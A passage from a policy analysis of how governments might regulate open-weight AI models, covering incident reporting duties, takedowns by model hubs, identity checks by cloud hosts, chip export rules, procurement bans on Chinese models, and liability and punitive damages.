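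The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No other federal power could serve the same purpose. The limits on this power would address many of the complaints about the Fable order. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with new findings. Each order would have to state what would end it, and the developer could demand a hearing in which the Secretary bore the burden of proof.

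An order would have limited reach over weights that had already been downloaded. It would apply to any model made by changing the original, including by "quantization, pruning, or merging with another model". But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who knew of the order and acted "in concert or participation" with them. A stranger who had downloaded the weights a month earlier and had no dealings with the developer could go on using them. The penalties of up to $10 million for each day of a violation and ten years in prison for a wilful one cannot deter people the order does not bind.

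According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill's limits on state law are aimed at SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois act. States could still regulate companies that use AI, so they could require a report from the clinic or, probably, from the app's maker. Both are more likely than the developer to know about the death.

| Rule | Who reports | What starts the deadline | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
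|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | The maker of a high-risk system | Becoming aware of the incident | 15 days, 10 for a death, two for critical infrastructure | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | The developer of a model with systemic risk | Learning that its model was involved | Two to 15 days | In force, though signing the Code is voluntary |
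| SB 53 | The developer | Discovering the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | In force |
| RAISE Act | The developer | Learning enough for a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer | Learning enough for a reasonable belief | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Not enacted |

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

AI incident reporting is too new to have much of a record, but US carmakers have had a similar duty since June 2021. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered them and the operators of driverless cars to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. They had to report serious crashes within a day until NHTSA extended the deadline to five days in 2025. The order counts a news story or a customer's complaint as notice of a crash, as well as data from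 the car.

In its first summary, in June 2022, NHTSA listed 392 crashes involving driver assistance over about ten months. Tesla accounted for 273 of them, or 70%. This did not show that Teslas were more dangerous, because many of them send crash data to the company automatically, whereas other manufacturers often had to wait for a customer to complain. NHTSA warned that such differences affected the totals. It also lacked figures for how far each company's cars had driven with the system on. The reports gave the severity of injuries for only 98 of the 392 crashes.

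Even Tesla missed many crashes involving its Autopilot system. When NHTSA closed an investigation of the system in April 2024, it found that Tesla mostly received data about crashes in which an airbag or similar device had deployed. Airbags deploy in only about 18% of the crashes that US police record. A damaged antenna or a poor mobile connection could also stop a car from sending data. Unlike these cars, a downloaded model has no known manufacturer, licence plate or built-in transmitter.

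The Cruise case suggests that reporting can fail even when a company knows what happened. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise had the video, and its staff met with California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department said it saw only the footage up to the first stop and learned about the dragging from another agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

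Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before that meeting. Staff had meant to rely on the video to show it, but a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of the footage, and nobody told them what they had missed. The firm blamed bad leadership and hostility towards regulators rather than a plan to deceive. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA had also left out the dragging. In 2024 the company paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and it paid a further $500,000 after admitting to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

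California discovered the omission within weeks because there was an injured woman, a second driver, a police response and another agency with its own information. A company that hosts a model could leave out the worst part of a conversation with much less risk of being contradicted. If someone runs the model privately, there may be no company that has a recording of the conversation.

### Adverse events in AI medical devices

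Medical device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the FDA, usually within 30 days. The duty begins when the company learns of information "from any source" that reasonably suggests its device may have contributed to the harm. Hospitals must also report deaths, so the duty covers an operator who sees the patient.

Few incident reports are filed for AI devices. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports to 823 devices that the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023. That is little more than one report per device over up to 14 years, and a handful of devices accounted for most of the reports. The other devices may have been very safe, but it is at least as likely that doctors did not recognise errors as the software's fault. When software misses a tumour, the result looks like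 any other clear scan until the patient falls ill, perhaps years later.

Many of the reports that do arrive are hard to use. For *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues read 429 reports about devices that contained AI. They judged that AI might have played a part in 108 (25%). Another 148 (34%) did not contain enough information to tell. A regulator who counted only the 108 might therefore miss some AI incidents, but counting all 429 would probably give a figure that is far too high.

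Late reports are a problem for medical devices generally. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) covers more than four million manufacturer reports. About 71% arrived within the 30-day deadline and at least 13% arrived later, most of those after more than six months. Many of the others had no usable date.

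None of these studies measures how many incidents went unreported. The best evidence on underreporting comes from medicines. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared reports with a fuller count of side effects, and found that the median share unreported was 94%. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI. There is little reason to expect better reporting for downloaded models, because victims may not know that AI was involved.

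### The incentive not to know

If a company has to report only what it knows, it can reduce its reports by learning less. Let *r* be the cost to the company of reporting an incident, including investigations and bad publicity. Let *k* be the cost of finding the incident, and *s* what the company saves by finding the fault early and fixing it. Looking for incidents then pays only if

*s* > *r* + *k*

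Suppose reporting an incident costs a company $2 million, finding it costs $100,000, and repairing the fault early saves $500,000. The company then loses $1.6 million on each incident it finds and reports. Heavier fines for hiding known incidents would not encourage it to look for them, because the fines would not apply to incidents it never found.

The picture changes if the company is also responsible for what it should have known. If an auditor has a probability *a* of finding an incident that the company ought to have found, and the fine is *P*, looking pays if

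*s* + *aP* > *r* + *k*

With a fine of $10 million, the auditor would need to catch more than 16% of such incidents. That is plausible for a hosted service that keeps logs. For private copies of a downloaded model, the auditor has almost nothing to inspect, so *a*, the share of incidents it catches, is close to zero and no realistic fine would be enough.

The figures are invented, and companies have other reasons to look for incidents, such as pride in their work and fear of a scandal. But the incentive also affects how they release their models. Suppose a model causes 100 serious incidents a year. If it is hosted, the developer notices 80 and reports them. If the weights are public, the developer hears about five. Someone comparing only the reports would conclude that publishing the weights had made the model 16 times safer. A milder form of this distortion affected the first crash reports,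 70% of which came from Tesla. Its record looked the worst because it had better data than other companies.

A regulator should therefore be careful about publishing league tables of incidents, and should not treat a large number of reports as a fault in itself. It could also require a minimum effort to find incidents, as Article 72 does. For an open-weight developer, that might mean maintaining a working reporting address, checking the main model-sharing sites for dangerous modifications, and asking the companies that host the model what they have seen. These steps would cost little, and an auditor could verify them.

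### Four ways to get better reports

Placing reporting duties on operators gives the responsibility to the party that knows most about incidents. A bank that runs a downloaded model on its own servers can log every answer and hear from any customer who is harmed. Stein and Dunlop mention arguments for limiting the monitoring of use to businesses that operate in high-risk industries or deploy autonomous agents, which would leave private conversations unmonitored. However, operators have the same incentive as developers to avoid looking for incidents, and criminal operators will not report any.

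Whistleblower protection works when somebody inside a company knows about an incident the company is concealing. At Cruise, more than 100 people could have called the regulator. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. The FRONTIER Act has no such provision, which seems a serious omission in a bill that depends heavily on what companies disclose. Even strong protection would not help with private copies of a model, since the developer's employees know no more about them than the developer does.

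Protecting people who report incidents lowers *r*, the burden of coming forward. The best-known example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and others describe their mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations reported within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. The system has collected more than two million reports. An AI version could offer the same terms to operators and hobbyists, who might admit that a fine-tuned model had started giving dangerous advice if they did not risk a fine. The reports would show what kinds of problems occur but not how often, because people choose whether to send them.

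Random audits can supply part of that missing rate. Suppose auditors examine a random sample of a hosted service's records and find 20 serious incidents, of which the company had already reported five. The company is reporting about a quarter of its incidents, so if it reported 50 that year, the true number was probably about 200. With such a small sample, any total from about 100 to 575 would be plausible. The method takes a lot of work when incidents are rare. If one conversation in 100,000 contained a serious incident, auditors would have to go through about two million conversations to find 20. They would also need strict privacy rules. The audits in the U.S. House of Representatives' bill check whether a company follows its own framework and do not require a sample of this kind.

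A regulator could protect honest reports from punishment and use random audits to catch those who exploit that protection by not looking for incidents. Combining these tools makes sense because each compensates for the other's weaknesses. Both have to target hosted services and operators who keep records.

### What California's open-source debates add

In summer 2026, more than 250 organisations, including Nvidia and Microsoft, signed a letter defending open-weight AI and asking for targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions. In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026) relates the letter to a wider problem with technology bills, many of which assume that one company makes a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens afterwards.

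His main example is California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025, which does not concern AI incidents but has the same flaw. It required operating system providers to ask for a user's age during account setup and to pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft could do this, but many versions of Linux, a free operating system that volunteers and small teams maintain, have no central accounts. The law also seemed to make people who had contributed a piece of code responsible for the whole requirement. After open-source developers objected, legislators revised it to exclude those who distribute software under licences that let others "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. Colorado did something similar.

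Slater argues that open projects should still face some regulation, but that duties should reflect "an actor's actual knowledge and control". He is clearly right about control. Developers could not obey a duty to monitor every private copy of a model, and small developers might stop publishing rather than risk a penalty. However, a broad exemption like the one for Linux would go too far for advanced models, because it would also remove duties that their developers can carry out, such as reporting test results or a flaw that a user has told them about.

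Basing a duty on what a developer actually knows is worse than basing it on what the developer controls, because a company can avoid knowledge by choosing not to look. A better test would be what the developer could have found out with reasonable effort, with more effort expected of larger developers. A volunteer group might only have to read its messages and pass on credible warnings. A company that has spent $1 billion on AI could reasonably be required to search public sites for dangerous versions of its model, and be held responsible for what a competent search would have found.

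## Duties on model hubs, cloud hosts and chip suppliers

Once a developer has published a model's weights, other companies often have more control over the model than the developer does. A website has to host the file for people to download it. Most people who use a large model don't own the chips it needs, so they rent them or pay a firm that already runs the model. Regulators turn to these intermediaries because they are few, easy to locate and fine, and able to cut off a user without knowing how the model works. Governments similarly require banks to check for money laundering.

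Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, "but only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is useful to a regulator if most users have to pass through it and the company that runs it can tell which of them to stop. Model hubs, cloud hosts and chip suppliers differ a good deal in both respects.

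| Intermediary | What it can see | What it can refuse | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub that distributes weights | Who uploaded a file, and which accounts or network addresses downloaded it | An upload or a download | Its own page, but no copies elsewhere |
| Firm that serves a model to customers | Accounts, prompts and answers, if it keeps logs | A customer or a kind of request | Its own service, at once |
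| Cloud provider that rents out machines | Who pays, for what hardware and for how long | A customer or a large order | The rented machines |
| Chip supplier | The buyer and the declared destination | A sale | Usually nothing after delivery |

### Takedowns from model hubs

A hub can remove a file within minutes, but this may have little effect if the file has been public for long. The company Runway published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face in October 2022. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that a public dataset used in the model's training contained images of child sexual abuse, and they recommended that sites stop distributing versions of the model without safeguards. Runway removed the model in August 2024, along with everything else it had published on the site, and did not say whether the findings were the reason.

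The model had been available for 22 months when it was withdrawn from Runway's page. Programs that fetched it from there stopped working until their users pointed them to another copy. Unaffiliated users put up a mirror on Hugging Face itself, so many people only had to change one line of code.

Runway acted on its own, but a legal order to Hugging Face could have covered the mirror too. To obey such an order, a hub has to recognise copies. Identical files are easy to find because they share a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. But compressing a model or changing a single weight produces a different hash. The hub then needs a lineage test, which checks whether one model was derived from another and produces errors when run across millions of files.

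Users can also move to another hub. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the image-model site Civitai banned models made to imitate real people. In July, 404 Media found more than 5,000 such models on Hugging Face, where users had reposted them. The ban may still have reduced the number of users, since some will not have followed the models to a new site, but nobody seems to have measured this.

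Hubs are valuable because they make large files easy to get. A million downloads of the reduced, 217-gigabyte version of GLM-5.3 would total 217 petabytes, more than most volunteers could afford to send. A peer-to-peer network avoids this cost because each downloader passes pieces of the file to others. Meta's first LLaMA model spread this way after it leaked. One person with an ordinary home connection of 100 megabits per second would need about five hours to download this version of GLM-5.3.

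A takedown is most useful in the first hours after an upload, and against new modified versions that few people have copied. Regulators can reasonably require hubs to act quickly on well-supported notices, block re-uploads of identical files, keep a record of the uploader and hear appeals. Requiring hubs to identify everyone who downloads a model is much more demanding. An essay in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to make such identity checks, which would destroy the core of open access and do little about domestic misuse.

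### Hosts and identity checks for cloud customers

A firm that serves an open-weight model to customers has nearly the same powers as the provider of a closed one. For example, Hugging Face could have stopped the LAMEHUG malware from getting commands by revoking the access tokens it contained, at least until the attackers found another host. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls that fail to achieve their aims, recommends focusing on the firms that provide access to models. That seems right, but it leaves out users who run models themselves.

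A cloud company that rents out a bare machine is in a weaker position. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule when the Biden administration left office a year later.

The reporting part of that proposal covered training, which can occupy thousands of chips for months. Running a downloaded model takes far fewer chips. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip per hour, four data-centre chips cost about $8,600 a month. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open model at a few thousand dollars of computing. Neither amount would stand out among the bills of a cloud company's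 ordinary business customers, and a spending threshold low enough to catch them would also catch many start-ups and university groups.

A cloud provider that knows who its customer is would still have to inspect the customer's files or memory to find out which model is running, and the same inspection at a hospital would expose patients' records. Some cloud machines now encrypt their memory so that even the provider cannot read it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) includes this technique, called confidential computing, among the safeguards that could make open models safer. It protects the hospital's data, but it would also prevent the provider from seeing what a criminal is running.

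A reasonable compromise is for cloud companies to verify the identity of anyone who rents more than a set amount of computing, keep the record for a limited time, and disclose it only under a court order after investigators have traced an attack to a machine. This would help investigators identify attackers without routinely inspecting other customers' records. It would not stop an attacker who used a stolen account or a foreign provider.

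### How much use still needs someone else's hardware

The reach of all these duties depends on how many people can run a model without help. The main constraint is memory, which follows from the number of weights and the number of bits used to store each one:

memory in gigabytes ≈ billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each, and users can compress them to 4 bits with some loss of quality. The table assumes 4 bits and leaves out the memory a model needs to keep track of a conversation.

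| Size of model | Memory | Hardware that could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights | 500 GB | A server with eight 80 GB chips |
| 405 billion, like Llama 3.1 405B | About 200 GB | Four such chips, or a desktop with 256 GB of suitable memory |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | A workstation or an expensive laptop |
| 8 billion | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop or a good phone |

GLM-5.3, at 217 gigabytes, would fit tightly on three 80-gigabyte chips or comfortably on four. It would also fit on a desktop computer that Apple sold in 2025 for about $10,000, with up to 512 gigabytes of memory available to its graphics processor. The desktop would run the model slowly and serve one person at a time. A determined individual with a moderate budget can therefore run one of the leading open models of 2026 at home, but a business with thousands of customers still needs a data centre.

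Intermediaries have more influence over harms that require a lot of computing. A fraud operation that writes to a million people needs a lot of computing every day and is likely to rent it. A person who wants one workable plan for an attack could get it by running a model overnight on their own desktop.

The hardware needed for a given level of ability is also shrinking. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip, yet it outscored Llama 3.1 405B, released 13 months earlier, on common reasoning tests. Gomes cites estimates that the price of getting a given level of performance from a model fell by 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the task, with about 40 times typical for mid-range tests.

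Suppose the hardware needed for some dangerous ability costs $200,000 today. A 20-fold drop to $10,000 would take about ten months if costs fell 40-fold each year, 16 months if they fell 9-fold, and more than four years if they halved. The published estimates are based on prices for hosted answers, and hosts save money by serving many customers on the same chips. A private user doesn't get that saving, so the cost of home hardware probably falls more slowly than 40-fold a year.

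Falling hardware costs can still greatly reduce the control that intermediaries provide. In a hypothetical example, 1% of the people who would misuse the ability could spend $200,000 on hardware, 10% could spend $10,000 and 60% could spend $2,000. As the cost fell from $200,000 to $10,000 and then to $2,000, the share who had to go through an intermediary would drop from 99% to 90% and then to 40%. In SentinelLABS's scan of exposed servers, home and telecom networks already had about as many hosts as the largest cloud companies.

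New abilities tend to appear first in models that need expensive hardware, so intermediaries have some control over them for a while. Duties on hosts and cloud companies can give defenders more time, much as a staged release does, but a regulator should expect each duty to cover a smaller share of a particular model's use every year.

### The November 2026 chip rule

Chip controls apply further from the harm than duties on model hubs or cloud hosts. A supplier knows who bought a chip and where it was supposed to go, but not what anyone runs on it. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and Chinese companies have responded in part by renting the same chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau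 of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how it works:

- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A company elsewhere counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those places.
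- Computing becomes significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or across several that work as a unit.
- The rule also covers a later change of use, even if the person who now holds the chips had no part in the original sale.
- Data centres that already provided this much computing to such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face possible restrictions on future exports.
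- Most exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, because of the risk that buyers will divert them.

Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equal to

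12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

or 95 servers with eight chips each. One such server can run a leading open-weight model. A data centre could stay below the limit and still give Chinese companies enough computing for dozens of copies, so the rule restricts training and large commercial services much more than ordinary use of published weights. It may reduce how many powerful open models appear in future, by making it harder for Chinese developers to train them, but it does nothing about the ones already in circulation.

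The same rule formally abolished the only US export category for model weights. The Biden administration had created the category in January 2025, with an exemption for published weights, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. American export law now controls chips more tightly and has no separate category for models.

The new rule is too recent to judge by its results, but smuggling has weakened earlier chip controls. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Department of Justice broke it up. At around $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips, or over 600 eight-chip servers. That might be too few to train the very largest models but would be ample for running existing ones.

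Gomes prefers controls built into the chips. In one version, each chip keeps a verifiable record of large jobs and limits the computing available to any job it cannot verify. This could let regulators keep some control over chips after they are sold. But it would not affect the chips people already own, and he accepts that it raises problems of scale and civil liberties. A chip that reports on its owner's work could easily be used for surveillance, and it would attract anyone who wants to disable other people's computers.

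### Barring Chinese models from federal contracts

Governments can also use their position as customers. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their 12 recommendations include barring these models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The chairmen also want an American open-weight initiative and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

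The situation has been compared to that of Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecoms companies whose equipment American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The House Homeland Security Committee expects models to be harder to trace than equipment, since a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

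The proposed ban would be hard to enforce because a contractor may not know that a supplier's software contains a modified version of Qwen. A bill of materials would help if every supplier filled it in correctly. A government could also test whether suspicious products were derived from Qwen, but a model trained on Qwen's answers rather than built from its weights might pass. Even so, most contractors would probably comply, because those that lie about their software risk losing their contracts and being prosecuted.

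The ban would mainly address dependence on Chinese suppliers and hidden flaws in their models. It would do little about criminals, since they aren't bidding for government work. The committee itself warns of a series of breaches at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

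The Trump administration is considering a lighter measure. Officials have discussed making companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash disclose their use of Chinese models, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The aim is to discourage reliance on these models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, according to a later Reuters story in the same paper, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. The three most used models on OpenRouter in October were Chinese. Disclosure would also give regulators a partial list, which they now lack, of which companies run which open models. The list would be more useful if it covered American models as well.

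In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes addressing the risk with mandatory safety testing for every model, wherever it comes from. This is the better approach to misuse, because an attacker gets the same help from an equally capable American model. Nationality matters more in procurement, where a government may reasonably worry about who trained the software its contractors depend on.

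### Could anyone enforce a ban on a published model?

MacCarthy would ban models that fail their tests, and he thinks a government could enforce the ban even after a model's weights are published. He argues that people would have to get the weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. He expects a ban to drive the model underground, where ordinary companies and users would find it as unattractive as other things sold on the dark web. He points out that governments outlaw guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material even though some people break those laws.

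He also quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues the opposite. Peng says published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would keep them from law-abiding American companies and researchers without stopping criminals abroad from downloading them.

MacCarthy understates how easily people can avoid the companies he names. Peer-to-peer networks and foreign hubs distribute the same files, and a $10,000 desktop can replace the cloud for some purposes. Guns are also a poor comparison, because seizing one leaves one fewer in circulation, whereas a deleted model file can be copied again from elsewhere. Copyright is a closer comparison, because enforcement has never eliminated pirated music, but most people are not determined to break the law, and enforcement has made piracy less convenient than paying for a subscription.

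Each man could be right about a different group of users. Suppose a model causes 100 accidental harms and 100 deliberate ones a year, and a ban leads 90% of ordinary users to stop using it but only 20% of malicious users. Total harm would fall by 55%, from 200 to 90. If 190 of the 200 harms were deliberate, it would fall by only 24%, and ordinary users would lose as much of the benefit. A ban is therefore easier to defend for a model that is dangerous in normal use than for one that is dangerous only when someone misuses it deliberately.

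A ban can also reduce what regulators are able to observe. Gomes argues that restriction without a supervised alternative moves people to places where nobody can audit their use. He cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey doesn't measure how many employees break the rules, and the tools were public chatbots rather than private copies of open models. Still, a government that closed every lawful host of a popular model would lose its best logs, and some customers would keep using the model at home. It could instead let licensed hosts keep serving the model with monitoring, and take down only modified versions that exist mainly to cause harm.

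Another difficulty is that a ban on supply would not make already downloaded weights useless, because they need no updates. By contrast, when the US Commerce Department banned new American sales of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024, it also banned updates to existing copies from late September. Users could lawfully keep the software, but antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates.

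### The industry's letter

The companies that would carry out these duties have mostly argued against broad restrictions. Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Slater discusses, had 25 signatories when it was published on July 24, 2026, and more than 270 organisations had signed by August 3, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed within days, although both sell mostly closed models, and that Anthropic had not signed.

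According to the letter hosted by Microsoft (2026), open weights create competition among cloud companies, chip makers and application developers as well as among model developers, and organisations with their own copy of a model avoid being locked into one provider.

These benefits are real, but the signatories have a stake in the outcome. Hugging Face distributes open models, Microsoft rents out the machines that run them and Nvidia sells the chips, so all three gain when people use open models more, and all three would bear the cost of new duties. The letter accepts targeted measures, which would seem to include a duty to remove a particular dangerous file or to keep verified records of large cloud customers, but would not include a general ban on Chinese open models.

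### Where American law runs out

The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, which limits what any American duty can achieve. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so exporting American technology to it requires a licence. The listing did not stop the company from giving GLM-5.3 to Americans through Hugging Face, because export controls restrict what leaves a country. The June directive on Anthropic's hosted models did cut off access, because the developer was American and still ran the models itself.

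Restricting American developers could make the problem worse. Another essay in Just Security argues that shutting down open-weight development in the United States would probably not slow China, and would push governments, universities and start-ups around the world towards Chinese models. American intermediaries would then have less influence over the models people used.

The Chinese government can stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model, which no American intermediary can do, but it has not settled how far to use that power. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that Xi Jinping called in a July speech for both encouraging open source and ensuring "security and controllability". The House Homeland Security Committee mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

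MacCarthy would close this gap by cooperating with China, but only on shared dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. He would strengthen the American position by barring any model that doesn't comply with safety requirements from the US market. The threat is weak against a company that gives its weights away and earns little from American users. It could become stronger because some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which gives those developers American revenue to lose.

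## Liability, insurance and compensation funds

The duties described so far specify in advance what a company must do. Liability makes the company pay for harm and lets it decide how to prevent it. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a $200 million harm by ten percentage points. A developer that would have to pay for the harm saves $20 million on average by taking the precaution, so it does so even if no regulator requires it. If only one such harm in ten led to a successful claim, the average saving would be $2 million, less than the precaution costs, and the developer would do better to take the risk.

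Detection probability is the chance that someone notices a harm and traces it to the responsible party. Under liability, the state does not have to monitor how people use a model, but a victim still has to find out afterwards who caused the harm, which is often the hardest part when the model's weights have been downloaded.

### Liability compared with regulation

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations that decide which of the two controls a risk better:

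- whether the companies or the regulator know more about the risk;
- whether the companies could pay for all the harm they might do;
- how likely it is that they would escape being sued;
- how much each system costs to run.

Developers know their own models better than a regulator does, which favours liability. Courts also act only after a harm, whereas a regulator has to inspect every developer. But lawsuits are expensive. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives. Two other considerations favour regulation of open-weight models. A small group can publish a model that does far more damage than the group could pay for, and victims may never learn that a model was involved.

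Governments can combine regulation with liability. In Shavell (1984), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, the regulator knows too little about each company's risk to set the right rule, and liability is too weak because some companies escape suit or cannot pay. In this model, using both is generally better than using either alone. The regulator can set a minimum standard for all companies, while the threat of a lawsuit gives those with unusually risky products a reason to do more.

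### Raising damages to make up for escapes

If companies often escape liability, courts can award higher damages against those found liable. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) argues that courts should ordinarily award damages above the harm if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. For a harm *H* and a detection probability *p*, damages of *H* ÷ *p* restore the incentive to prevent harm, because a company that pays ten times the harm one time in ten pays the full harm on average.

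But a company can't pay more than it has. If its assets are *A*, then

expected payment = *p* × the smaller of (*H* ÷ *p*) and *A* = the smaller of *H* and *pA*

The table applies this to a harm of $200 million and a company with assets of $500 million.

| Detection probability | Damages needed | Most the company can pay | Expected payment | Share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million | All |
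| 40% | $500 million | $500 million | $200 million | All |
| 20% | $1 billion | $500 million | $100 million | Half |
| 10% | $2 billion | $500 million | $50 million | A quarter |
| 1% | $20 billion | $500 million | $5 million | One-fortieth |

Higher damages restore full deterrence only if the chance of detection is at least 40%. At 10%, they still help, because they raise the company's average payout from $20 million to $50 million. At 1%, the company can almost ignore the risk of being sued.

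By the same arithmetic, developers can expect to pay less if they release models in ways that make harm hard to trace. If victims could trace half the harms from a hosted model, the company in the table would expect to pay the full $200 million. If it published the weights and victims could trace only one harm in 20, it would expect to pay $25 million for the same harm. A government that relied on liability alone would therefore give developers a reason to publish the weights of their riskiest models, although a company that earns its money from hosting has stronger reasons to keep them private.

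American law also limits punitive damages. In 2003 the US Supreme Court held that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A detection probability of 10% would require punitive damages of nine times the compensation, just inside that limit, but a probability of 1% would require 99 times. Sharkey (2013), in *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages*, observes that the court has all but rejected deterrence as a justification for them and prefers retribution, although states keep some freedom to set their own aims.

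The deterrent effect of punitive damages is also uncertain in practice. *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* (1998) compares American states that allow them with those that do not, and finds no significant difference in accident rates, chemical spills or injuries from medical malpractice. The comparison may miss some of the effect, because a company that sells nationwide faces liability in the strictest states wherever it is based. Polinsky and Shavell themselves warn that when a court punishes a corporation, the cost often falls on shareholders and customers rather than the employees responsible.

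No award could cover a catastrophe, since the developer would be bankrupt and there might be no working court. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that when a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a disaster, the court should add damages for the disaster that did not happen. The developer would then be penalised while it can still pay. However, this depends on near misses coming to light, and one on a private computer probably would not.

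### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the court considers reasonable. Shavell finds that both rules lead to the right amount of care when courts have good information and companies can pay. The two rules differ when detection is poor.

Suppose a release has a 50% chance of causing $200 million in harm, and a precaution costing $35 million would cut the chance to 10%. The precaution prevents $80 million of harm on average, so it is worth taking. Under strict liability with ordinary damages, it saves the developer $80 million multiplied by the detection probability, so it pays for itself only if that probability is above about 44%. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing, so the precaution saves it $100 million multiplied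 by the detection probability and pays for itself if that probability is above 35%.

Negligence also suits open weights because the court looks mainly at what the developer did before release, such as how it tested the model and what it removed from the training data, and the developer has records of that. But the court has to decide what reasonable care was, which is difficult when the technology is a few months old. A careful developer also pays nothing for the harm that remains, $20 million on average in this example. Shavell shows that companies in this position do too much of the risky activity, which here would mean releasing too many models.

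### Combining liability with testing

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles model AI regulation when nobody knows beforehand how much harm an algorithm will do to others. They find that requiring approval or testing is not enough to reach the best outcome for society. A test can keep a bad product off the market, but a developer that won't have to pay for the harm still has a reason to take more risk than is good for society. If testing is cheap, combining it with liability comes close to the best outcome, even when developers can pay for only part of the damage.

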